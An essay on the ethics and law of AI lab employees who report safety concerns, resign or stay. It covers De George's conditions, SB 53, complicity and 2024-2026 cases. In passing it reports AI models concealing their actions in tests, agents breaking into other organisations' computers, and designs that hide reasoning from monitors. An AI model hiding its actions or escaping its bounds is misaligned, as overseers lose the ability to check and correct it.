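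A whistleblower can report to someone inside the organisation, to a supervisory authority, or to the public through the media. Boot (2022) points out in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* that going to the public raises the most ethical questions. It is usually also the most dangerous option for the whistleblower.

### De George's conditions

The best-known account of when someone has to go that far comes from Richard De George, who denied that Ford's engineers had to be heroes. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his 1981 wording. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

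1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
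5. there is strong evidence that publicity "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

Later versions differ in ways that matter to Ruth. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* requires only that a whistleblower have good reason to believe disclosure will probably prevent the harm without causing unreasonable harm in turn. She also has to try internal channels only as far as is reasonable, given the danger to others and her own safety. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) makes documented evidence one of the conditions for being allowed to speak at all.

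Under the 1981 wording, hardly anyone would have a duty to go public, because there is rarely strong evidence beforehand that a disclosure will work. Ruth would also have to reach the board before Monday. The softer wording is more useful, partly because it takes into account what the whistleblower stands to lose.

Some writers hold that anyone who is permitted to blow the whistle is also obliged to. *Whistle-blowing and morality* quotes this view from an engineering ethics textbook by Martin and Schinzinger, and objects that whistleblowing can't be both mandatory and heroic. That objection seems too quick, since we can admire someone who suffers terribly for doing her duty. But it does expose an awkward habit of praising whistleblowers as saints while writing codes that treat what they did as routine.

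Michael Davis thought De George's conditions were a poor fit for real whistleblowers. De George treats whistleblowing as a fairly ordinary duty to prevent harm, but whistleblowers often suffer badly. Many of them reveal lies or fraud that put nobody in physical danger. Most also fail to prevent the harm. Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified about the Challenger after the astronauts had died.

Davis instead based the duty on complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly contributing to it. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that, on this view, complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences. Ruth would therefore have a reason to speak even if nobody listened, because the company used her work to release the model. De George's defenders reply that he described some cases in which whistleblowing is justified and never claimed to cover them all.

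Complicity explains well why Ruth may not sign a false report. It is less helpful for deciding whether she should go public, because she could often stop contributing without warning anyone, by refusing to sign or by leaving. Whether she should accept a large personal loss to warn the public still depends mostly on what the warning is likely to achieve.

### Why AI strains the conditions

In 1978 an outside engineer could buy a Pinto, crash it and examine the fuel tank, but nobody outside Ruth's company can do anything similar with an unreleased model. To check Ruth's concern, an impartial observer would need the model, Sam's test and probably several days. Ruth's transcripts are on the company's computers, and if she copied them she could face a lawsuit before anyone had read them. The company could also answer that it has since trained a new version without the problem, and that might be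 true.

The harm is harder to establish too. Ruth knows that the model hid its actions in 11 of 200 runs, but she doesn't know whether it will ever do so where it could do harm. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the released model will cause a serious accident, and a 20% chance that a public warning would get it withdrawn in time. Her warning then has a 1% chance of preventing an accident, so she can't have strong evidence that it *will* prevent one.

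If the accident would make forty people ill, it is hard to argue that she must give up her career for a 1% chance of preventing it. If it would kill 10,000 people, the same chance would save a hundred lives in expectation, and a rule that let everyone stay silent would be too lenient. But if we drop the last two conditions whenever somebody mentions extinction, every frightened employee will have a duty to go public about every suspicion. A sensible revision would accept a lower chance of success when the possible harm is greater, but still require evidence specific enough for an outsider to check.

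That requirement is easier to meet for some warnings than for others. Reasonable people disagree enormously about whether AI will kill everyone, so no document Ruth has would convince an impartial observer that it will. She could much more easily convince one that a test failed 11 times and that the company's report omits this. De George's conditions therefore work better for exposing a false statement about safety than for exposing a danger that nobody has yet seen.

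### What speaking up has cost

Jeff Morris came close to meeting all five conditions. He worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, whose financial planners gave elderly customers advice that lost them a great deal of money. According to Novakovic, Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the regulator to act, and went to the media in 2013. His disclosures led to the dismissal of the planners and helped bring about a national inquiry. But the bank also dismissed Morris, his family left under the financial stress, and he developed post-traumatic stress disorder.

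People remember Morris partly because his case was extreme. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) notes that only a few empirical studies of whistleblowing exist, so nobody can give Ruth reliable odds.

In 2024, OpenAI's exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade departing employees to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. In May, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, which he put at around 85% of his family's wealth.

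Within days of press reports about these terms, OpenAI announced that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, so Kokotajlo could keep his equity. The change would not help Ruth much, because her shares have not vested. *Certified Safe* (2024) identified losing equity as a reason employees don't tell the government about dangerous activities.

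OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is harder to judge. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had raised concerns that new model designs, which write down less of their reasoning, would be harder for people to monitor. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

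OpenAI says it was investigating a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that the company's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. They examined the three employees' phones and found that some of the employees had used disappearing messages to talk to him. On 9 October, OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in a public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement.

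The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared.

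OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, telling her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI didn't have a problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

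Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. A company sincerely looking for a leak will suspect the people who talk to outsiders, and for some safety staff that is part of the job. Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI not to publish personnel files, but it doesn't explain why the company would refuse to give the people it dismissed a written reason. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Whatever OpenAI's motive was, those colleagues can't know what to avoid if nobody will tell them what the dismissed staff did wrong.

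At Google DeepMind in Britain, the threat to employees who spoke out came from their contracts. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was not allowed ever to criticise Google. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that current employees then checked their contracts and some found the same wording.

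On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had stopped applying the clause after employment in its terms for new hires. Existing contracts stayed the same, and new hires still can't disparage Google while they work there. The promise not to enforce the clause offers some protection, but a cautious researcher might reasonably want it written into her contract, because a later executive could change the policy. One employee doubted that the clause had ever been enforceable and thought its purpose was to intimidate people.

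### What the law protects

The law makes some of these risks smaller. The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Does it protect telling the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and general labour law | Employees | Breaches of the law; for certain safety staff, also catastrophic risks | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including agency staff | Crimes, other legal breaches, dangers to health and safety, and a few other failures | Only in narrow circumstances |
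| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, trainees and some relatives | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | If official channels fail or the danger is imminent |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | No |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth is clearly one of them. She can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority over her, even if the company has broken no law. According to the text on FindLaw, the law also requires large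 developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and report to directors every quarter.

If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps an employee whose employer controls most of the records. The rule might have helped Korbak and his colleagues if they could show that OpenAI acted because of concerns they had raised with managers, but METR is not on the list of protected recipients.

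The definition of danger is much less helpful. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that a model's deception of its developer doesn't count as a critical safety incident if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour, which probably excludes Ruth's 11 runs. She might still have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic risk, but she would have to judge on a Sunday night whether the risk met that threshold.

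She has better legal protection if the company lies. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee, including Karl, can therefore report such a statement to the government with legal protection. So California law, like De George's conditions, works better for exposing a false statement than for warning of a danger.

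SB 53 doesn't protect Inés, because she works through an agency. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but a final amendment removed them. In the study of 30 cases, at least 90% of whistleblowers were employees of the organisation that did wrong. That could mean contractors rarely see wrongdoing or rarely dare to report it.

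The penalties are also small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, though an employee can also sue for damages. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the law has a more basic problem, because companies don't have to report the specifics of a risk before it causes harm, which leaves the moral burden of reporting it to particular employees.

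British law covers more people. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act cancels any part of a contract that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law protects from retaliation. DeepMind's clause could not lawfully stop a tester from reporting a danger to health and safety through the proper channels. But it might still stop her from saying that Google is developing AI too fast, because an opinion about strategy is not usually a protected disclosure. To be protected if she went to the press, she would normally need to have raised the matter with her employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, and her decision would have to be reasonable in the circumstances.

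The EU directive resembles De George's conditions more closely. It protects a person who goes public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. The directive doesn't cover a danger that involves no breach of EU rules, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so hiding such a risk may well be a breach.

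The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, a dismissed employee could get her job back and double her lost pay, as Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to start again.

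California's protections may not last either. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House members were working on a package that would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. It isn't clear whether SB 53's whistleblower protection would survive.

### Should more employees object?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks staff should object far more often, loudly inside their companies and sometimes by quitting and speaking in public. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put into it. Many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and executives fear that staff who lose faith in them will leave. He also argues that AI is moving too fast for anyone to wait for legislation.

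One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. After public criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that limited state laws, but Wiblin thinks the changes it has described don't go far enough. He urges people inside Anthropic to keep objecting.

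Employees' objections sometimes work. OpenAI gave up its threat to vested equity within days, and Google changed its terms for new hires within two weeks of Liguori's interview. But we hear more often about objections that worked than about those that managers ignored. These successes also concerned contracts and policy drafts, which a company can change cheaply, so they are weaker evidence that a complaint would stop a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

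Companies also have good reasons to keep secrets. A rival could copy an unreleased design, and a criminal could use a detailed account of a weakness before the company fixed it. Secrecy can also help safety. After The Information's story, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like its own employees' but told employees not to share model architectures with METR.

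These reasons justify secrecy about how to build or attack a model, but not about the fact that it failed a safety test. Ruth could tell a regulator how often the model concealed its actions without revealing anything useful to a rival. Balesni and Korbak had a harder problem, because their safety concern was about the architecture, one of the company's most valuable secrets. Someone with that kind of concern needs to be able to report it to someone who can keep the secret and act on the concern.

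Wiblin is therefore right about internal objection, which puts no secrets at risk and should not harm an employee's position. Companies can also reduce the fear of talking to outside reviewers with fairly little effort. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover. Korbak has asked for similar rules. Public disclosure needs a stronger justification, but it is easier to justify when a company punishes internal objections.

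### When going public costs too much

Ruth may reasonably decide not to go to the press, because her evidence is confidential, the chance of success is small, and she has a child to support. A rich engineer with other job offers would find the same decision harder to justify, though neither of them should ignore the problem.

Employees still have to tell someone who can act. Ruth should write down what she found, how sure she is, whom she told and what they replied, and send it to the executive through the company's own systems. A written warning is harder to ignore than a remark in a corridor. If a review later shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing, a court may find it negligent, so a memo gives managers a financial reason to respond. They may also wish she hadn't written it, and she should expect some coldness.

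Good records also protect Ruth. If she uses disappearing messages, as security experts often recommend, she can't later show an investigator that she shared nothing secret. She should also avoid taking confidential files home as insurance, because that could give the company a genuine reason to dismiss her. Before she goes further, she can talk to a lawyer. Transformer notes that the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a charity, helps some employees get free legal and technical advice.

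If the executive ignores the memo, Ruth may have to take her concern to the board's safety committee or the attorney general. This is riskier than writing a memo, but the law forbids retaliation, she doesn't have to persuade the public, and she gives no secrets to a rival. If she believes many people could die, she should probably accept a serious risk to her career to report it. Inés has less protection and less of an obligation to act. She can tell Ruth what she saw and answer truthfully if an investigator asks. Karl can confirm in writing that Ruth's result is real, which would make it harder for managers to dismiss her as one anxious tester. He has no good excuse for refusing. Sam can correct anyone who misdescribes what his test measures.

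Refusing to sign a false statement is different, because De George's last two conditions don't apply to it. Ruth only has to know that the statement is false. She doesn't need to convince an outsider or predict whether her refusal will stop the release. She could still lose her job and her $3 million, and this is one of the few cases in which morality can require her to risk that much, because signing would help deceive the people who rely on her. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, so it would cover her if the false report were illegal. She should put her reasons in writing, so that the next tester who receives the report knows why she didn't sign it.

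## Does a worried employee have to resign, or to stay?

Ruth refused to sign the false report, another tester signed it, and the company released the model. She still has her job and must decide whether to keep testing models for people who ignored her last result. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic faced much the same decision in 2026, and some who agreed about the danger made opposite choices.

### Three resignations and a reply

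On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published his resignation letter to colleagues, warning that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to write and study poetry. As Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted, he didn't specify why he was leaving, so outsiders can't tell which decisions troubled him or whether a different one would have kept him.

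Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week for a much narrower reason. In an essay for the *New York Times*, she objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, an objection that doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Hitzig feared that an advertising business built on those conversations would have an incentive to manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent.

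Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years on the capabilities staff at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In posts reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't understood what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

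Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under control. In a later post, which Financial Express reprints, he wrote that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about future systems that improve themselves. His colleague Samuel Marks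 also supported Coxon's account and kept his job. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

The two men disagreed less about the risk than about the company, which Coxon considered irresponsible and Hubinger thought was doing what it could. Each may also have made the right choice for his own job, since Coxon was making models more powerful and Hubinger was trying to make them safe.

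### Eight former employees

On 5 October *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in different years. Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, worried about a painful transition for workers and thought people had neglected it while arguing about present-day bias and eventual extinction.

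Most of them had known about the dangers when they joined but had since lost trust in the people in charge. Coxon decided to leave after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. By his account, some of those involved no longer expected governments to act in time. He had always assumed that society would take the problem seriously as superintelligence approached.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left that company too. He thought OpenAI justified its work by emphasising the benefits of AI and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and the irresponsibility of its competitors. In his view, both companies concluded that they should build more powerful models.

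Daniel Kokotajlo, who was willing to give up his OpenAI equity rather than promise silence but eventually kept it, described a kind of "moral debt" that a company takes on when it gathers power by doing something it admits is dangerous and promises to use that power for good later. As long as its rivals keep going, the company can always put off keeping that promise. Kokotajlo had also tried to change OpenAI from inside, and found that its leaders listened well and agreed, but then did nothing.

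David Robinson's resignation, which he explained in *The Atlantic* that same week, was closer to Ruth's situation. He had led the writing of OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve model launches. Huxiu reports that successive launches left him and his colleagues little time to consider deeper changes. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards had worked for chatbots, but that AI that acts in the world needs the layers of protection of an airport or a nuclear power station.

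These interviews explain very well why people leave, but they can't show whether most worried employees should. The magazine chose people who had already left, and someone who has given up a career has reason to think the decision was right. Hubinger, who stayed, has a similar reason to defend staying.

### Complicity

One argument for leaving is that an employee who stays may be complicit in what the company does, even if resigning would change nothing. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a wrong that a group commits if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which killed about 25,000 people. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so the city would have burned as badly without any one of them. If responsibility required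 making a difference, no airman would be responsible for the destruction. Kutz thought the airmen were each accountable because they knew what the raid was for and helped to carry it out.

If Karl, the capabilities engineer, believes the next model will endanger the public, he is in a similar position. He shares the project's aim of making the model more powerful, and he knows what his code is for. Ruth's position is less clear, because she is trying to find dangers but the company can also use her work to get a model released.

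Kutz's argument applies only if the group is doing something wrong, and Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether it is. An employee who sincerely thinks her company makes a disaster less likely isn't admitting to complicity when she says the technology is dangerous. But she needs a reason to think her company reduces the risk, and a general belief that other companies are worse is a weak one.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the wrong is, how much a person contributes, whether she acts knowingly and freely, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. By this measure, Karl would be much more complicit than Inés, who reads transcripts for an agency and is very far removed from the decision.

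Lepora and Goodin also argue that it can sometimes be right to be complicit. One of their cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where the aid agencies that fed the refugees were also sustaining the organisers of the genocide, who controlled the camps. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed longer to treat the sick. Lepora and Goodin think the agencies that stayed were still helping the killers, even if their intentions were good. An agency that stayed had to show that the lives it was saving justified that help.

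The same reasoning fits safety staff better than a rule that they must never contribute to harm. Ruth can stay if she prevents enough harm, but she has to keep checking that she does. If she finds after a year that managers have acted on none of her results, she is still contributing to the releases and can no longer justify it by the harm she prevents.

### Respectability, money and status

A safety team also makes a company look responsible. Customers and officials may feel reassured that someone like Ruth works there, without knowing that nobody has to listen to her. Holly Elmore, an activist who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls this safetywashing. In a forum comment, she wrote that the average effective altruist was complicit in it, because the movement has supported safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

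People outside these companies have had the same worry. Anthropic invited dozens of religious scholars to confidential meetings on the moral character of its models. Luke Burgis, a Catholic writer, declined because he suspected the company wanted moral credibility for a direction it had already chosen. According to Huxiu, several who went didn't know afterwards how their advice would affect the company's decisions.

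The objection applies more to famous people than to Ruth, whom the public has never heard of. An employee can also withdraw some of this respectability without resigning. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, he made it harder for anyone to use his presence as evidence that it had one. An employee who is allowed to say only reassuring things in public has a much better reason to leave.

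Elmore's other argument is about judgement. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a long-running forum thread, she wrote in June 2025 that many people in effective altruism cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world. She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing the companies. A former OpenAI employee largely agreed, replying that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect people, including those "who think they are unaffected".

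Marks reports that the senior staff with the most shares are the most worried, whereas they should be the calmest if wealth simply blinded people to the danger. Money may instead affect what people conclude from their worry. Someone who reasons "This could kill everyone, so I must help the most careful company win" can keep her salary with a clear conscience. Her conclusion could still be true, but she should trust it less than one that would require her to give something up.

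People outside the companies have incentives too. An activist can gain status by condemning the companies, and a resignation can make an unknown researcher famous. Elmore has given worried employees good reason to get a second opinion from somebody with nothing to gain, but she hasn't shown that everyone who stays is corrupt.

### "Someone else would do it"

Karl may reply that if he left, the company would hire another engineer. Ruth could say that if she left, the company might hire a worse tester. Both are arguments from replaceability, but one is much stronger than the other, as some invented numbers show.

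Karl is one of 300 engineers on a two-year project. If he resigns, the company takes two months to replace him with someone 95% as productive. It loses two months of work, plus 5% of the other 22, or about three months in all. The project takes 7,200 months of work, so if progress is proportional to work, his departure delays the model by about eight hours.

Over the same two years, four of the company's models will have a serious fault that routine tests miss. Ruth would find three of the four faults. If she resigns, her post stays empty for nine months, during which an average of 1.5 faulty models go out unnoticed. Her successor finds half of the remaining 2.5 faults, or 1.25. So the company finds, on average, 1.75 fewer faults than if Ruth had stayed.

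If she leaves a company that fixes every fault it knows about, nearly two additional dangerous models reach the market. But if managers act on only one report in ten, the difference falls to less than 0.2 of a model. Being hard to replace is a good reason for her to stay only if someone uses what she finds. Whether Karl stays or leaves makes very little difference.

The numbers would be different for a capabilities engineer with rare skills, whose departure could delay a model by months, or for a tester doing routine checks that anyone could learn in a week. Coxon, whose resignation mattered because of what he wrote about it, seems to have been closer to Karl. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile in the Hindustan Times, describes him as one of hundreds of similar researchers in Silicon Valley.

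Karl might add that his successor would probably care less about safety, so it's better to have him there when staff try to persuade the company to stop. That could be a benefit, provided he would speak up. If he hasn't objected to anything in three years, he shouldn't count on finding the courage to do so then.

Replaceability is a much weaker defense against the charge of complicity. A man who drives the getaway car for a robbery can't excuse himself by proving that the gang had a second driver waiting, because he still took part. And if the excuse worked for Karl, it would work for each of the other 299 engineers, including the one who replaces him, and nobody would be responsible for building the model.

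On an account like Lepora and Goodin's, being easy to replace could still make Karl less complicit, because a person who supplies what nobody else could have supplied contributes more than someone who does ordinary work. But he remains partly complicit because he does the work. If he believes the model will do serious harm, he should stop building it, even though that will delay the model by only eight hours.

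A worried employee doesn't always have to resign. According to the Wall Street Journal profile, a friend once tried to persuade Coxon to move away from pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but Coxon didn't. Karl could ask to work on the recording code or to help Ruth with her tests. If the company refuses and he has savings, he no longer has a good reason to stay.

### What staying can achieve

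Some safety work is only possible inside a company. Ruth can test a model weeks before outsiders see it, ask the people who trained it why it behaves as it does, and suggest a fix before the company announces a launch.

Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote about demandingness, left a grantmaking organisation in November 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explained that he thought this might be where he could do most to make AI safer, though he was very uncertain and also thought the technology carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. Very few people can influence what a frontier company tells its model to value, and nobody can do it from a university. Elmore recounts in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”* that she accused him of selling out.

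Carlsmith's reasoning works better for his job than for most jobs at the same company, because someone who shapes how the model treats people can directly make it safer. The reasoning is weaker for a sales manager who hopes to influence the company's culture through casual conversation, or for an engineer who plans to earn a promotion before turning to safety.

Staying can also give an employee a chance to influence decisions. William Saunders worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years and was there when the company drafted its framework for dangerous capabilities. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be a critical risk, a level that could mean millions of deaths. Saunders recalls that a senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models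 at the two highest levels of risk unless it first made them safer.

Outsiders could hardly have done that, since they didn't know about the draft. But Saunders was still uneasy because the chief executive could overrule the advisory group. He later resigned, as did many or all of the others who had spoken up. By the time OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements in response to a rival, the people best placed to remind the company why it had made the original promise had left.

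Staff also have almost no influence over some subjects. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about its contracts with the Pentagon, Sam Altman told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that," The Decoder reports. A worried employee should therefore ask what people in her position have been able to change. For example, testers influenced OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

The argument for staying that is hardest to test is "I need to be here when it matters," because that moment can always lie in the future. People who save their influence for it may never use any. They can test the argument early by trying to change a small decision. An employee who can't get the company to add two days to a testing schedule probably won't get it to abandon a model worth billions.

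### What resignations have changed

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Inside the companies, the posts started conversations and made it easier for people to speak. The article also reports that one Anthropic employee said Coxon had taken the group chat public, and that workers at several companies urged their executives to pause.

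Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed. Such agreement among rivals is unusual, and the timing suggests that Coxon's resignation influenced it, but he may only have brought forward an announcement that was coming anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a more careful pace two days before Coxon resigned, and the break-in at Hugging Face had frightened people since July.

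It is much harder to find anything the companies did differently because of him. Both had already taken steps to pause some training that summer, after their own models got into other organisations' computers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Executives also told staff that they would slow down alongside their rivals, which doesn't commit any company to slowing down first. The Irish Times adds that the companies feared that agreeing on a pause would break competition law, and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

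The February resignations seem to have changed less. Sharma's letter drew more than seven million views, but it made no request that Anthropic could grant or refuse. Hitzig did name a policy, but neither departure is known to have affected what the companies did next. In the same week as both departures, Axios reported in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* that OpenAI had closed its mission alignment team.

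The clearest change in conduct came in 2024, when OpenAI withdrew its threat to departing employees' vested equity. Saunders writes that this happened only after the terms became public and the company came under pressure from inside and outside. Former employees provided the facts, and some of the pressure came from people who still worked there. The demand to withdraw the threat was also specific and easy to meet.

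Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in the same month. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* He then joined Anthropic and continued his safety research, according to HuffPost's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*. Moving to a rival took a skilled person away from a company he distrusted but kept him in the field. Joe Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR in August 2026. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies so that they don't evaluate themselves.

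These cases give Ruth some reason to leave with a specific complaint and somewhere useful to go, but little reason to expect that leaving will stop a model.

### Who can afford to go?

A person who leaves can lose unvested shares, a salary, access to the newest models and most of her friends. After Kokotajlo left, one researcher told him that he was nobody now and asked who would protect him. Coxon told *New York Magazine* that staying had been a way of coping with powerlessness, since an employee could at least watch the next model being trained.

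Staying has drawbacks too. Ruth may spend years helping to release models she distrusts, and if she objects she could lose her job anyway. NPR reported that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn called the company's reasons pretexts, which the company denies. Coxon described a slower strain, with his worry growing until "it kind of snapped".

Wealth matters because an engineer with $10 million in vested shares can't say that resigning would ruin his family. If he thinks his work is seriously wrong, the only remaining question is whether he is right. But his wealth doesn't oblige him to resign from a job that does good.

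The same resignation can be much harder for an employee on a work visa. A foreign engineer on an American H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. If she has a husband and a child at a local school, they may have to leave as well. She therefore has good reason to look for another job before she resigns, but less reason to spend the next three years on work she believes could kill people, because most of the hardship comes from leaving suddenly.

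Dependants have a similar effect. Ruth may owe her six-year-old a secure home, but not one worth $3 million more. A parent has a much stronger reason to stay if the company's insurance pays for expensive medical treatment that their child needs. Even then, the parent should try to move away from the most harmful work.

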